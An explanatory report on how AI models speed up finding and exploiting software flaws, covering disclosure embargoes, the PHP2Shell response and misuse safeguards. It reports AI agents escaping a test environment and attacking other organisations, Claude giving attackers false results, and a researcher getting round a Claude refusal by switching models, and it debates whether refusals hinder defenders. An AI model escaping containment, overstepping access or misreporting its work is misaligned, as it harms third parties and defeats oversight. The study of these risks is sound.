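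The study also raises a question about Anthropic's decision to withhold technical details for 30 days after a patch. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model", and thinks the waiting period gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's own results support her for about half of the flaws. For the other ten Firefox patches, its strongest model at the time couldn't build an exploit from the fix, but a full description of the flaw might well have helped it. Withholding the details also hinders attackers who have only weaker models.

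### Clues that come before the release

In an open-source project, attackers may not have to wait for a patch to be finished. In August, Willison (2026) quoted an account of one case by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after OCaml developers posted a proposed security fix online for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that tried the kind of attack the fix was meant to stop. The developers normally discuss such a fix for a few days and release it within a week or two.

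The flaw was probably one in a web library that let a request reach files outside the folder the server was supposed to share. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the private report to 11 August and the public proposal to 14 August. So the flaw became public three days after it was reported, before any user could install a fix.

Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were following public repositories. The ten minutes are weak evidence for this, because automated scanners constantly try old tricks of this type on websites, and a probe isn't a successful attack. His own experiments gave better evidence: AI agents found flaws from slight public hints. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed it.

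He argues that an embargo ends when the first useful clue appears, whatever the agreed date. A clue might be a proposed fix, a new test, or an unexplained change to code that handles passwords. Open-source projects produce such clues constantly because they work in public. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), his remedy is to patch and release sooner after a clue appears. Willison adds that communities will need new procedures but doesn't say what they should be.

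If he is right, some well-meant openness is now riskier. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, so that companies further down the supply chain can prepare for the update. Naming the product carried little risk when finding the flaw took an expert months. The risk is still small for something as large as Windows, where an attacker would have millions of lines to search, but an agent could search a library of a few thousand lines in an afternoon.

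A fix can also be public for months without reaching users. Most projects develop new code in a main version and maintain one or more released versions for users. When maintainers fix a flaw in the main version, somebody has to copy the fix to each release they still support, which is called *backporting*. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looks for missing backports, which he calls backport gaps. He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that many well-known projects had not backported fixes for serious vulnerabilities.

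He thinks the maintainers recognised the danger. The note attached to the fix often gives the number of the security advisory, which is how he found the worst cases. But backporting is manual work, only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams prefer to spend their time on features. Some had set up automation that they never used or that didn't work properly.

Nisimi now runs a continuous search and says his results number "in the thousands". He hasn't said how many of those an attacker could use, and his employer sells security products. But there are independent examples. The security firm Calif found a flaw in QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, then learned that the developers had already fixed it in version 11.0.0 in April 2026 but never copied the fix to the stable 10.x versions. Users who had installed every 10.x update were still vulnerable,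 even though the fix was public.

Official warnings have also slowed. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, reported that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks. He releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the notes. Until a flaw has its number, scanning tools may miss it, as they did with Log4Shell.

### Systems that stay unpatched anyway

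Many organisations patch so slowly that it makes little difference whether an exploit takes an hour or a month. Orca Security reported in 2026 that 46 per cent of the organisations it studied were still exposed to Log4Shell, more than four years after the patch. It also found that 29 per cent were exposed to React2Shell, which lets an attacker run code on a web server. That figure is more worrying because the flaw is much newer. Orca has an interest in reporting high numbers, and "exposed" may mean one forgotten test machine in a company of thousands. Still, the figures fit Sild's complaint that the fix exists and people don't install it.

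Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* lists closing the patch gap first among its recommendations. Governments can order faster installation, at least on their own machines. In July 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that attackers were already using, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Three days is fast for a large agency, but the first exploits in Anthropic's study came faster, and the three days began only after somebody had noticed an attack.

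### When the update does the damage

Administrators have a good reason to wait before patching, because updates sometimes break things. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years (Associated Press, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage.

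The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The outage shows that even an organisation with far more expertise than most can make mistakes when it patches in a hurry. But one outage isn't enough to estimate how often hurried patches fail, and that week's other failures aren't further examples because they don't bear on patching.

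Whether to wait is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose one update in 200 breaks a company's system, at a cost of $100,000, and a week of testing would catch the problem. Testing then saves an average of $500 per update. If a successful attack would cost $5 million, the week of waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack during that week is below

500 ÷ 5,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

When exploits took a month to appear, a company could reasonably assume that waiting a week to install a patch posed less risk than a failed update. Now that exploits can appear within hours, that may no longer be true, especially for a system that anyone on the internet can reach. A hospital has more reason to wait, because a failed update to a machine in use may injure a patient. People also give more weight to failed updates than to attacks, because they know who installed the update that stopped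 the payroll but don't notice the attack that an update prevented.

Rushing can cause mistakes in writing a patch as well as in installing it. A fix may be incomplete, like the old one in Ghostscript, or create a new flaw, as following the advice in one OSS Scanner report to curl would have done. A maintainer with 30 days and forty other reports has less time to catch either error.

### Who pays for speed

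Shorter disclosure deadlines put almost no burden on the finder. Anthropic helps by drafting patches and pacing large batches of reports, but the maintainer still has to test each patch, release it, and answer users if it fails. If she misses the deadline, her users are also put at risk, because the details become public before they have a patch to install. This pressure is reasonable for a company like Microsoft, which can hire engineers and has sometimes been slow only for convenience, but it is harder to justify for a volunteer.

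Faster releases shorten the time when a fix is public but not yet released. Mozilla, which has paid staff to do the work, now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. When a library releases every week, the makers of every product that contains it must decide each week whether to rebuild and test. A project can instead keep the fix private until the release is ready, which removes the clue that Madhavapeddy worries about. But fewer people then review the fix, so mistakes are more likely to get through.

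Automatic updates protect people who would never install updates themselves, and for browsers and phones they are probably the best remedy available. But users and administrators lose the chance to test updates first, and an attacker who takes over a project can send out a malicious version. Orca describes a campaign that compromised more than 796 npm packages with over 20 million weekly downloads. The faster everyone installs new versions, the less time anyone has to notice that one is malicious. Automatic updates also do little for factory controls, medical devices and much household equipment, which may be updatable only during fixed maintenance periods or only by a manufacturer that no longer supports them.

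A maintainer can also fix a flaw quietly, under a dull description, and hope that attackers overlook it. This takes no extra work and used to be tolerably effective. In Anthropic's study, the researchers told the models which changes were security fixes, so the study doesn't show that quiet fixes have stopped working. Nisimi found his worst cases through changes that carried an advisory number, so leaving the number out may still slow attackers down. But an agent can easily read every change to a project, whereas the people who maintain older versions, build products on the library or run it on their servers need the label to know that an update is urgent. A quiet fix therefore puts them at risk, and some of them will end up with the missing backports that Nisimi searches for.

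Some remedies don't require a patch. Silvanovich mentions vendors that temporarily disable the vulnerable part of a program, and Patchstack's rules block suspected attacks on websites. Users may lose a feature for a while in the first case, and legitimate requests may be blocked by mistake in the second, but the protection can arrive the same day. This works best where a vendor or hosting company can apply the change for everyone, and few open-source libraries have a way to do that.

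The Linux Foundation's Akrites, launched in June 2026, offers companies and maintainers a single shared disclosure process, with people who will step in when a project has no active maintainer. That would help where a 30-day deadline is hardest to meet. OpenUK, a British open-source body, objects that Akrites is confidential and funded by vendors, which fits badly with open source's habit of working in public. Members learn of a flaw early and can prepare, while a small company that uses the same library learns of it when the fix comes out, at the same time as attackers.

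## The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, released fixes for two vulnerabilities that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The researchers who showed that the flaws were exploitable used OpenAI's models, not Claude. The case is still relevant to the dispute over Claude Code Security because it is the largest test so far of coordinated disclosure for a discovery made with AI. Defenders got the head start that Anthropic had argued for in February and spent ten weeks preparing in private.

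Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, cites an estimate that PHP runs 69.7 per cent of websites whose server language is known. The two flaws, which security firms call PHP2Shell, affect versions going back more than a decade. PHP's developers rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

### A weakness known since 2024

PHP's developers had noticed part of the problem two years earlier. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working for the Foundation, a non-profit that funds work on the language, found the first signs of the flaw while fixing a different one reported by an outside security audit. The team suspected it might be exploitable, but nobody found a way to exploit it, and other bugs looked more urgent.

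The team tried to repair it, but every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the repair stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames it on the team's way of making decisions and the shortage of people who know that part of PHP. The team has since started to allow majority decisions.

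OpenAI's programme for open-source security restarted the work. The company announced it on 22 June in *Patch the Planet* (2026), promising that engineers would review the models' findings before maintainers saw them and help with the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. PHP joined, and the Californian security firm Calif began to audit it. In a later statement, also called *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI credits Calif with finding a critical flaw using the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

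The dates below come from the Foundation, except for the attempt on 17 October and the hour of the release, which Poireault reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw, but nobody can show how to exploit it |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working exploit, and OpenAI reports the same underlying flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports further ways to attack |
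| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patches |

PHP's developers knew of the first flaw and got stuck on choosing a repair, which partly supports Ashley's claim in February that discovery was never the constraint. But they had let the flaw wait because nobody could prove it was dangerous, and Calif supplied the proof within two weeks of starting. In *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, Krebs (2026) quotes Wiz as saying that exploiting the flaws was close to the limit of what human researchers could manage, and that AI models had made it much easier.

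Earlier in the year, the Foundation also had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos. It credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the danger clear, so the Mythos scan apparently hadn't done so. This is weak evidence about which model is better, since Calif's researchers spent 12 days on PHP and may have directed their model much more closely.

The patches came out 71 days after Calif's report. That is within the customary 90-day deadline, but a 30-day limit like the one Anthropic will apply from January would have expired on 10 September, six weeks before the patches. PHP would have needed the separate timetable that Anthropic allows in hard cases. It isn't clear how much of the 71 days the team spent on the repair. The Foundation says the flaw was its security staff's top priority from 11 August, but in the timeline that Willison reproduced, PHP's security team took 28 days to acknowledge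 it. The team may have started work before it formally replied.

### The last days of the embargo

The attempt on 17 October came through a commercial anonymising network and reached a *honeypot*, a decoy server that security companies run to attract attackers and record what they do. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

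Three days later, a pseudonymous user of Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, leaked some information about the flaws. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) says the project then brought the release forward. The Foundation's account implies that the original target was 22 October, but Poireault gives it as the 21st. For 23 hours after the vulnerability IDs began to circulate, the public knew that PHP had a serious problem but had no official patch to install.

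Many operators shut their sites down and waited. They included several governments and Nintendo (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*), as well as French public administrations, the University of Vienna and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre (Poireault). Banks in Japan also went offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Some of these sites would have needed a short interruption to install the patch anyway, but the leak made it longer and gave nobody time to plan it.

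The preparation did help some of them. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on rules against the attack at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, eleven hours before the patches were released. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it. By the time he posted later that day, the count was in the millions.

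### Attempts and break-ins

The millions were requests that attempted the attack, and nearly all of them seem to have failed. Riley reports that by 22 October the makers of Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress sites, had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes and had confirmed no compromises among over five million sites. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said the same day that no attack had yet succeeded. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses sending such requests in the first five days. About 130 new addresses appeared each day from Friday to Sunday, without the growth one would expect if attackers had found a method that worked everywhere.

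Some early reports of break-ins proved unreliable. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

The first confirmed successful attacks were on decoys. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, recorded 35 on his own honeypots, which he had configured to make the attack easy. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts up to 28 October and two successes, both from one address a week after the patch. Many of the attempts may have reached sensors that weren't vulnerable, so these figures don't give a success rate for ordinary servers. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig,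 2026) reports that the company's count was at least six a day later. GreyNoise counts a success only when an attacker runs commands on one of its own sensors, so none of the six had a victim.

The most serious report of victims came from Dream, another security company. Dream said a suspected Chinese group had used PHP2Shell against firewalls from a large vendor, which it did not name, and had got into servers affiliated with the American government. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls the exploit AI-assisted and reports 25 compromised servers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 firewalls and targets in four countries. The two counts may cover different machines.

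Dream says it recovered the attackers' tools and attack logs, which is much better evidence than a burst of suspicious traffic. But only Dream has reported the campaign, and Greig treats the government breach as an allegation. Dream's Kfir Fleischer told him that PHP2Shell alone hadn't given the attackers full control of the firewalls, so they combined it with a flaw in Linux. The campaign was targeted and took preparation, unlike the indiscriminate attacks on websites that many people had feared.

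### Who was first, and did the secrecy work?

*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "To our knowledge, frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did." Amazon's record doesn't contradict this, because Calif reported its exploit 67 days before the attempt on the honeypot. Only evidence of an attack before 11 August would prove OpenAI wrong. An attacker who used the flaws sparingly might have left none, so OpenAI needed to say "to our knowledge". Its statement also leaves out the PHP developer who noticed the first flaw in 2024.

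Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that the attacker of 17 October could have either stolen the details of the flaws or found the flaws independently. The two possibilities call for opposite remedies. If someone told under the embargo leaked the details, the embargo included too many people. If the attacker found the flaws alone, PHP should have ended the embargo and released the patches sooner, even if fewer companies were ready. Amazon has not published anything that shows which happened.

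Nine days after the release, Whittaker judged that the embargo had "largely held" and admitted that he had expected a wave of mass hacking. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote on the day of the release that the process had in some ways been a model but broke down "at the moment of truth". They agree about most of the facts. The details stayed out of public view for 70 of the 71 days, but Krazit is right that the last day was the worst time to lose control, because site owners had to choose between closing their sites and waiting unprotected.

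Whittaker also thought defenders had been lucky, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The honeypots had neither the patch nor Cloudflare's rules, yet attackers seldom got into them in the first week, so the difficulty of the attack probably explains the small number of early break-ins better than defenders' preparation does. The public exploits mostly didn't work, according to Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator who also wrote that defenders had "lucked out". Greig had predicted in an article of 21 October that attackers would have working exploits within an hour of seeing the patch, and Anthropic's experiments with Firefox would have suggested the same.

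This was partly luck and partly because Calif and Trail of Bits didn't publish their working exploits. Trail of Bits' chief executive described his company's as "production-grade", able to work on ordinary servers under load. If that is accurate, a reliable attack was possible in October, and most attackers hadn't built one yet.

### The people who had to repair PHP

Many of the people who handled the crisis had started only recently. The Foundation set up a security team for PHP and the projects around it in May 2026. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to help with incoming reports, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to make PHP harder to attack. Another engineer, Volker Dusch, works on AI and security. From August, several people worked on the flaws full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. If Calif had sent its report a year earlier, most of this help would not have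 been available.

Whittaker cites a Reuters interview in which the Foundation's director said it had one full-time employee. That can be true even though several people worked full time on the repair, because the Foundation also pays contractors. Even with contractors, the Foundation has very few people for software this widely used.

Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person decides every case.

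The October patches left gaps, despite ten weeks of preparation and help from several security companies and OpenAI's best models. On 26 October, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reported a related flaw that the Foundation left for a routine release because it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings. That was a sensible way to save effort and spare site owners another emergency. The November release was harder to delay. It came four weeks after the first patches (Slashdot, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026), and one of its seven critical fixes dealt with an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a vulnerability that reopens the original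 route of attack.

### Servers with no patch to install

PHP's developers issued patches only for version 8.2 and later. Joviane Jardim of the Swedish security firm Detectify told Greig that roughly half of all PHP websites run older versions. If PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites, then about

0.70 × 0.5 = 35 per cent

of websites had no official fix and could get one only by moving to a newer version, which may break the site. Some will have got protection from a hosting company or a firewall. Jardim worried most about the forgotten ones, since a site that nobody has updated for years probably has nobody watching it either.

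Unpatched servers are hard to count precisely. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* scans the internet and updates its totals every hour, but it relies on the version number each server reports. Some servers hide theirs, and Linux distributors often add a fix to an old version without changing the number, so a server can look vulnerable when it isn't. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

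Besides websites, PHP runs inside routers, storage devices and the control panels of office equipment, whose owners may not know it is there. Sanabria considered these low-risk as long as strangers can't reach them over a network, and advised patching public websites first. The firewalls in Dream's report are the kind of exception he meant, because firewalls are often exposed to the internet.

### OpenAI's plan, and who hears first

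On the day of the release OpenAI proposed a standard procedure for flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess the harm it could do, and write and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Selected organisations get early notice so that they can adapt the fix to older releases or write firewall rules.
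3. Governments join. For PHP these included the White House, CISA and foreign partners.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the release, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps operators install the patch.

The first stage addresses the problem PHP had in November. OpenAI based the plan on its experience with PHP, so the coalition may already have used models to attack the October fixes, but if it did, the models missed something.

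OpenAI would choose who hears about a flaw early based on how many others the organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers would have the final say, and each participant would receive only the details it needs. This favours companies like Cloudflare, with good reason, because one rule there protects a great many sites whose owners will never hear of the flaw, though people who run their own servers get no such help.

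Published criticism of the PHP response has mostly been about the leak and the lack of money, rather than the choice of insiders. But OpenUK's objection to the secrecy of Akrites applies here too. Governments are also awkward insiders, because some of their agencies use unpatched flaws for spying.

Each additional insider also makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* organisations has a chance *q* of letting the secret out, and they act independently, the chance that it holds is

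(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at half a per cent, 20 organisations keep the secret about 90 per cent of the time and 100 organisations about 61 per cent. The half per cent is an invented figure, used to illustrate a real choice on which OpenAI has asked for advice. Under OpenAI's plan, the group would reconsider the date if the flaw leaked or attackers started using it, which is roughly what PHP did on 20 October.

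OpenAI also asks how to fix old versions that no longer get updates, and whether governments or operators that have lost administrative access to their own machines might use a vulnerability to patch them. It imagines a permanent scan of the whole internet that would warn site owners or repair their sites directly. This could reach some of Jardim's forgotten servers, but repairing them would mean changing other people's computers, and if a patch broke an old site, the damage might go unnoticed for as long as the vulnerability had.

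The plan may also be too slow for the number of flaws OpenAI expects. The company says it has already found several other significant vulnerabilities and that such findings will "increase sharply in the coming months". The PHP response took ten weeks and involved several companies and governments. A coalition could perhaps manage that a few times a year, but if flaws this serious start arriving every month, most will have to go through the ordinary process, with whatever staff each project has.

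## How close are attackers' abilities?

Even if attackers could find Anthropic's 500 flaws too, as Woodruff guessed in February, knowing about a flaw wouldn't get them into anybody's computer. The dispute at the launch conflated three abilities that models gained at different times, and the invented thumbnail library shows how they differ. *Finding* its flaw means noticing that the library can reserve too little memory for a large picture. *Exploiting* it means building a picture that makes the program run the attacker's instructions despite the operating system's protections. An *intrusion* also requires getting the picture onto a photo site's server, moving from there to the machine that holds the customer records, and copying those records before anybody notices.

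### From a crash to a working exploit

In early 2026 the best models on sale found flaws easily but rarely exploited them. Ben Asher and colleagues measured the difference by giving Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in Firefox and asking it for an attack that read and wrote a file on the target machine. It succeeded in two cases after several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000.

Even those two exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections. The most important was the *sandbox*, which confines a web page's code so that one flaw doesn't expose the whole computer. The researchers estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. On 6 March they concluded that defenders had the advantage but warned that it was unlikely to last very long.

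It lasted about a month. On 7 April Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the Firefox test, again without the sandbox. In 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. That control is often most of the way to an exploit.

The researchers didn't say how many attempts produced the 181 exploits, so the figure isn't a success rate. It also isn't a count of separate flaws, since Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports and Mythos Preview must have exploited some flaws more than once. But extra attempts can hardly explain the improvement. If Opus 4.6 had 400 attempts, Mythos Preview would have needed about 36,000 to reach 181 exploits at Opus 4.6's success rate.

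The same researchers also tested the models on a much wider range of software, about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes such projects continuously. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. They graded the worst crash on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, where an attacker fully controls which instructions the program runs next.

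| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1, at tier 3 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* mistakenly puts the older models' single best crashes at tier 5, which hides the main result. Between the two generations, the number of lesser crashes roughly doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but all ten targets were fully patched, and an attacker can run the search again.

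Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely, because the kernel has several layers of protection. In nearly a dozen cases, though, it combined two to four flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user already on the machine full control of it.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains why Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic more than its skill at finding flaws. An exploit usually consists of several *primitives*, each of which does one forbidden thing, such as reading a piece of protected memory. Mythos Preview could build the primitives and join them into a complete attack, even for users who didn't know how. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening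 for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

### Running an intrusion

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the third ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with vulnerable machines. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the improvements in two April models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as among the largest AISI has observed. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish.

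The ranges are easier than a well-run company's network, since nobody is watching them and the model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. A harder test came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a review of what AI systems have done in vulnerability research, that no human directed these attacks. Over days to weeks, the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, independently confirmed this.

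By the summer, models inside a laboratory could carry out all three stages against real organisations. Criminals did not necessarily have the same models, but the abilities of the best models were growing quickly. AISI measures these abilities by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of an expert's work, that a model completes in 80 per cent of attempts. In November it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since beaten the February estimate as well.

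### What attackers have done with models

Attackers were using models for intrusions before Anthropic launched Claude Code Security. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that targeted about 30 organisations and that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude Code did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, mostly with ordinary open-source tools.

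Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the attackers had to check its results. They couldn't skip all of the review that slows defenders down, although Woodruff had argued that attackers could.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help with preparation. 560 of them (67 per cent) used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had broken into. The share of accounts that the researchers scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

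That rise is hard to interpret because Anthropic designed the score and picked these accounts because it had enough detail about them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the change. But they also saw more requests for help that an attacker needs only after breaking into a network, such as listing its accounts, and this increase is harder to attribute to the scoring.

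Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes more serious cases. In one, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search network and security products for vulnerabilities around the clock. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though Anthropic doesn't report that the products' makers confirmed them. The group's own lab tests did confirm several flaws in a major security product, and the group built working exploits for other equipment. It used commercially available models, as Sild and Woodruff had warned attackers would.

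Other attackers in the September report relied much less on new flaws. A Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of operations against more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian, and mainly got in by tricking people into giving up access to their accounts. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters mostly started with stolen passwords and keys. In one case they went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that AI-written exploits are a danger, but that AI poses a greater risk by speeding up every other part of an attack. A code scanner would have stopped few of these attacks, which support Baer's remark that most intrusions don't begin with a zero-day.

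Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and it chose which cases to publish. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Microsoft had separately investigated the Russian group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi, so at least that part of the account doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

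Data from other security teams doesn't yet show a general surge in attacks due to AI. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents, and they cite Mandiant's 2026 report on this point. They also found that, among flaws added to the American government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. VulnCheck likewise found no change in the share of flaws that attackers exploit by the day of disclosure.

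Mandiant puts the average time from patch to first attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, five days in 2023, and minus seven days in 2025, so on average the first attack in 2025 came a week before the patch. Most of that fall happened before models could find vulnerabilities in real software, so AI can't have caused that part of it.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the calm. Defenders may be keeping up with a faster supply of flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't record. Their data don't show which is right. The second seems more likely for the first half of 2026, when most of the banned users were still asking for malware. The catalogue data also stop in mid-July, before the more capable open models came out. And because the catalogue lists flaws, it would omit an intrusion that began with a stolen password, even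 if AI did much of the work.

### How Anthropic tries to favour defenders

Anthropic uses several safeguards to detect and block misuse. *Probes* monitor the model's internal computations as it reads and writes, looking for patterns associated with misuse. *Classifiers* are separate systems that sort requests and answers into permitted and forbidden. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks some traffic in real time, including requests to build ransomware or copy out stolen data in bulk.

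Other requests, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable, can help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic handles the riskier ones through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets practitioners continue this work once Anthropic has checked that their role is defensive.

Anthropic gave access to the Mythos Preview model only to the companies and open-source developers in Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did despite early fears that they would help attackers. In the short term, they think attackers might gain more if AI companies release such models carelessly.

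Some evidence suggests that the restrictions work. In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models, although it can't count misuse it failed to detect. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. Still, Lbath and colleagues rate the general evidence for access controls as weak, because nobody has measured their effect on misuse.

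The controls also hinder legitimate work, because defenders use exploits as evidence that a flaw is serious. PHP's developers left a dangerous flaw unfixed for two years because nobody could show how to exploit it, and Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed a serious FreeBSD flaw if Mythos Preview hadn't built a working attack. A safeguard that blocks exploit writing denies this evidence to unverified researchers. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can switch to another company's model, as Madhavapeddy did when Claude Fable refused his request.

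*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to release or withhold AI systems, lists other burdens on defenders that nobody has measured, including how often controls block them by mistake, how long they wait for an exemption, and whether they can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems. A hospital investigating a break-in may not be allowed to send patient files to an AI company in another country. It needs a model it can run itself, and Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos that way.

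The same work separates two delays that people often treat as one. The first is how long a sophisticated attacker needs to get a substitute for the withheld model by any means. The second is how long an ordinary defender needs to get one that it can afford and legally use. Suppose the first is three months and the second is eight. Glasswing's partners then have a three-month lead, but a hospital outside the project spends five months defending itself against a better-equipped attacker. If attackers also need eight months, withholding the model doesn't harm the hospital in this way, and the hospital benefits from every flaw the partners fix in the software it uses.

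Anthropic's hosted product and OSS Scanner have since given some of those outside Glasswing part of the benefit. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in April that publicly available models could still find hundreds of flaws for organisations that had never tried one. Those left out of Glasswing could therefore search their code, but they had much less help working out which findings an attacker could exploit.

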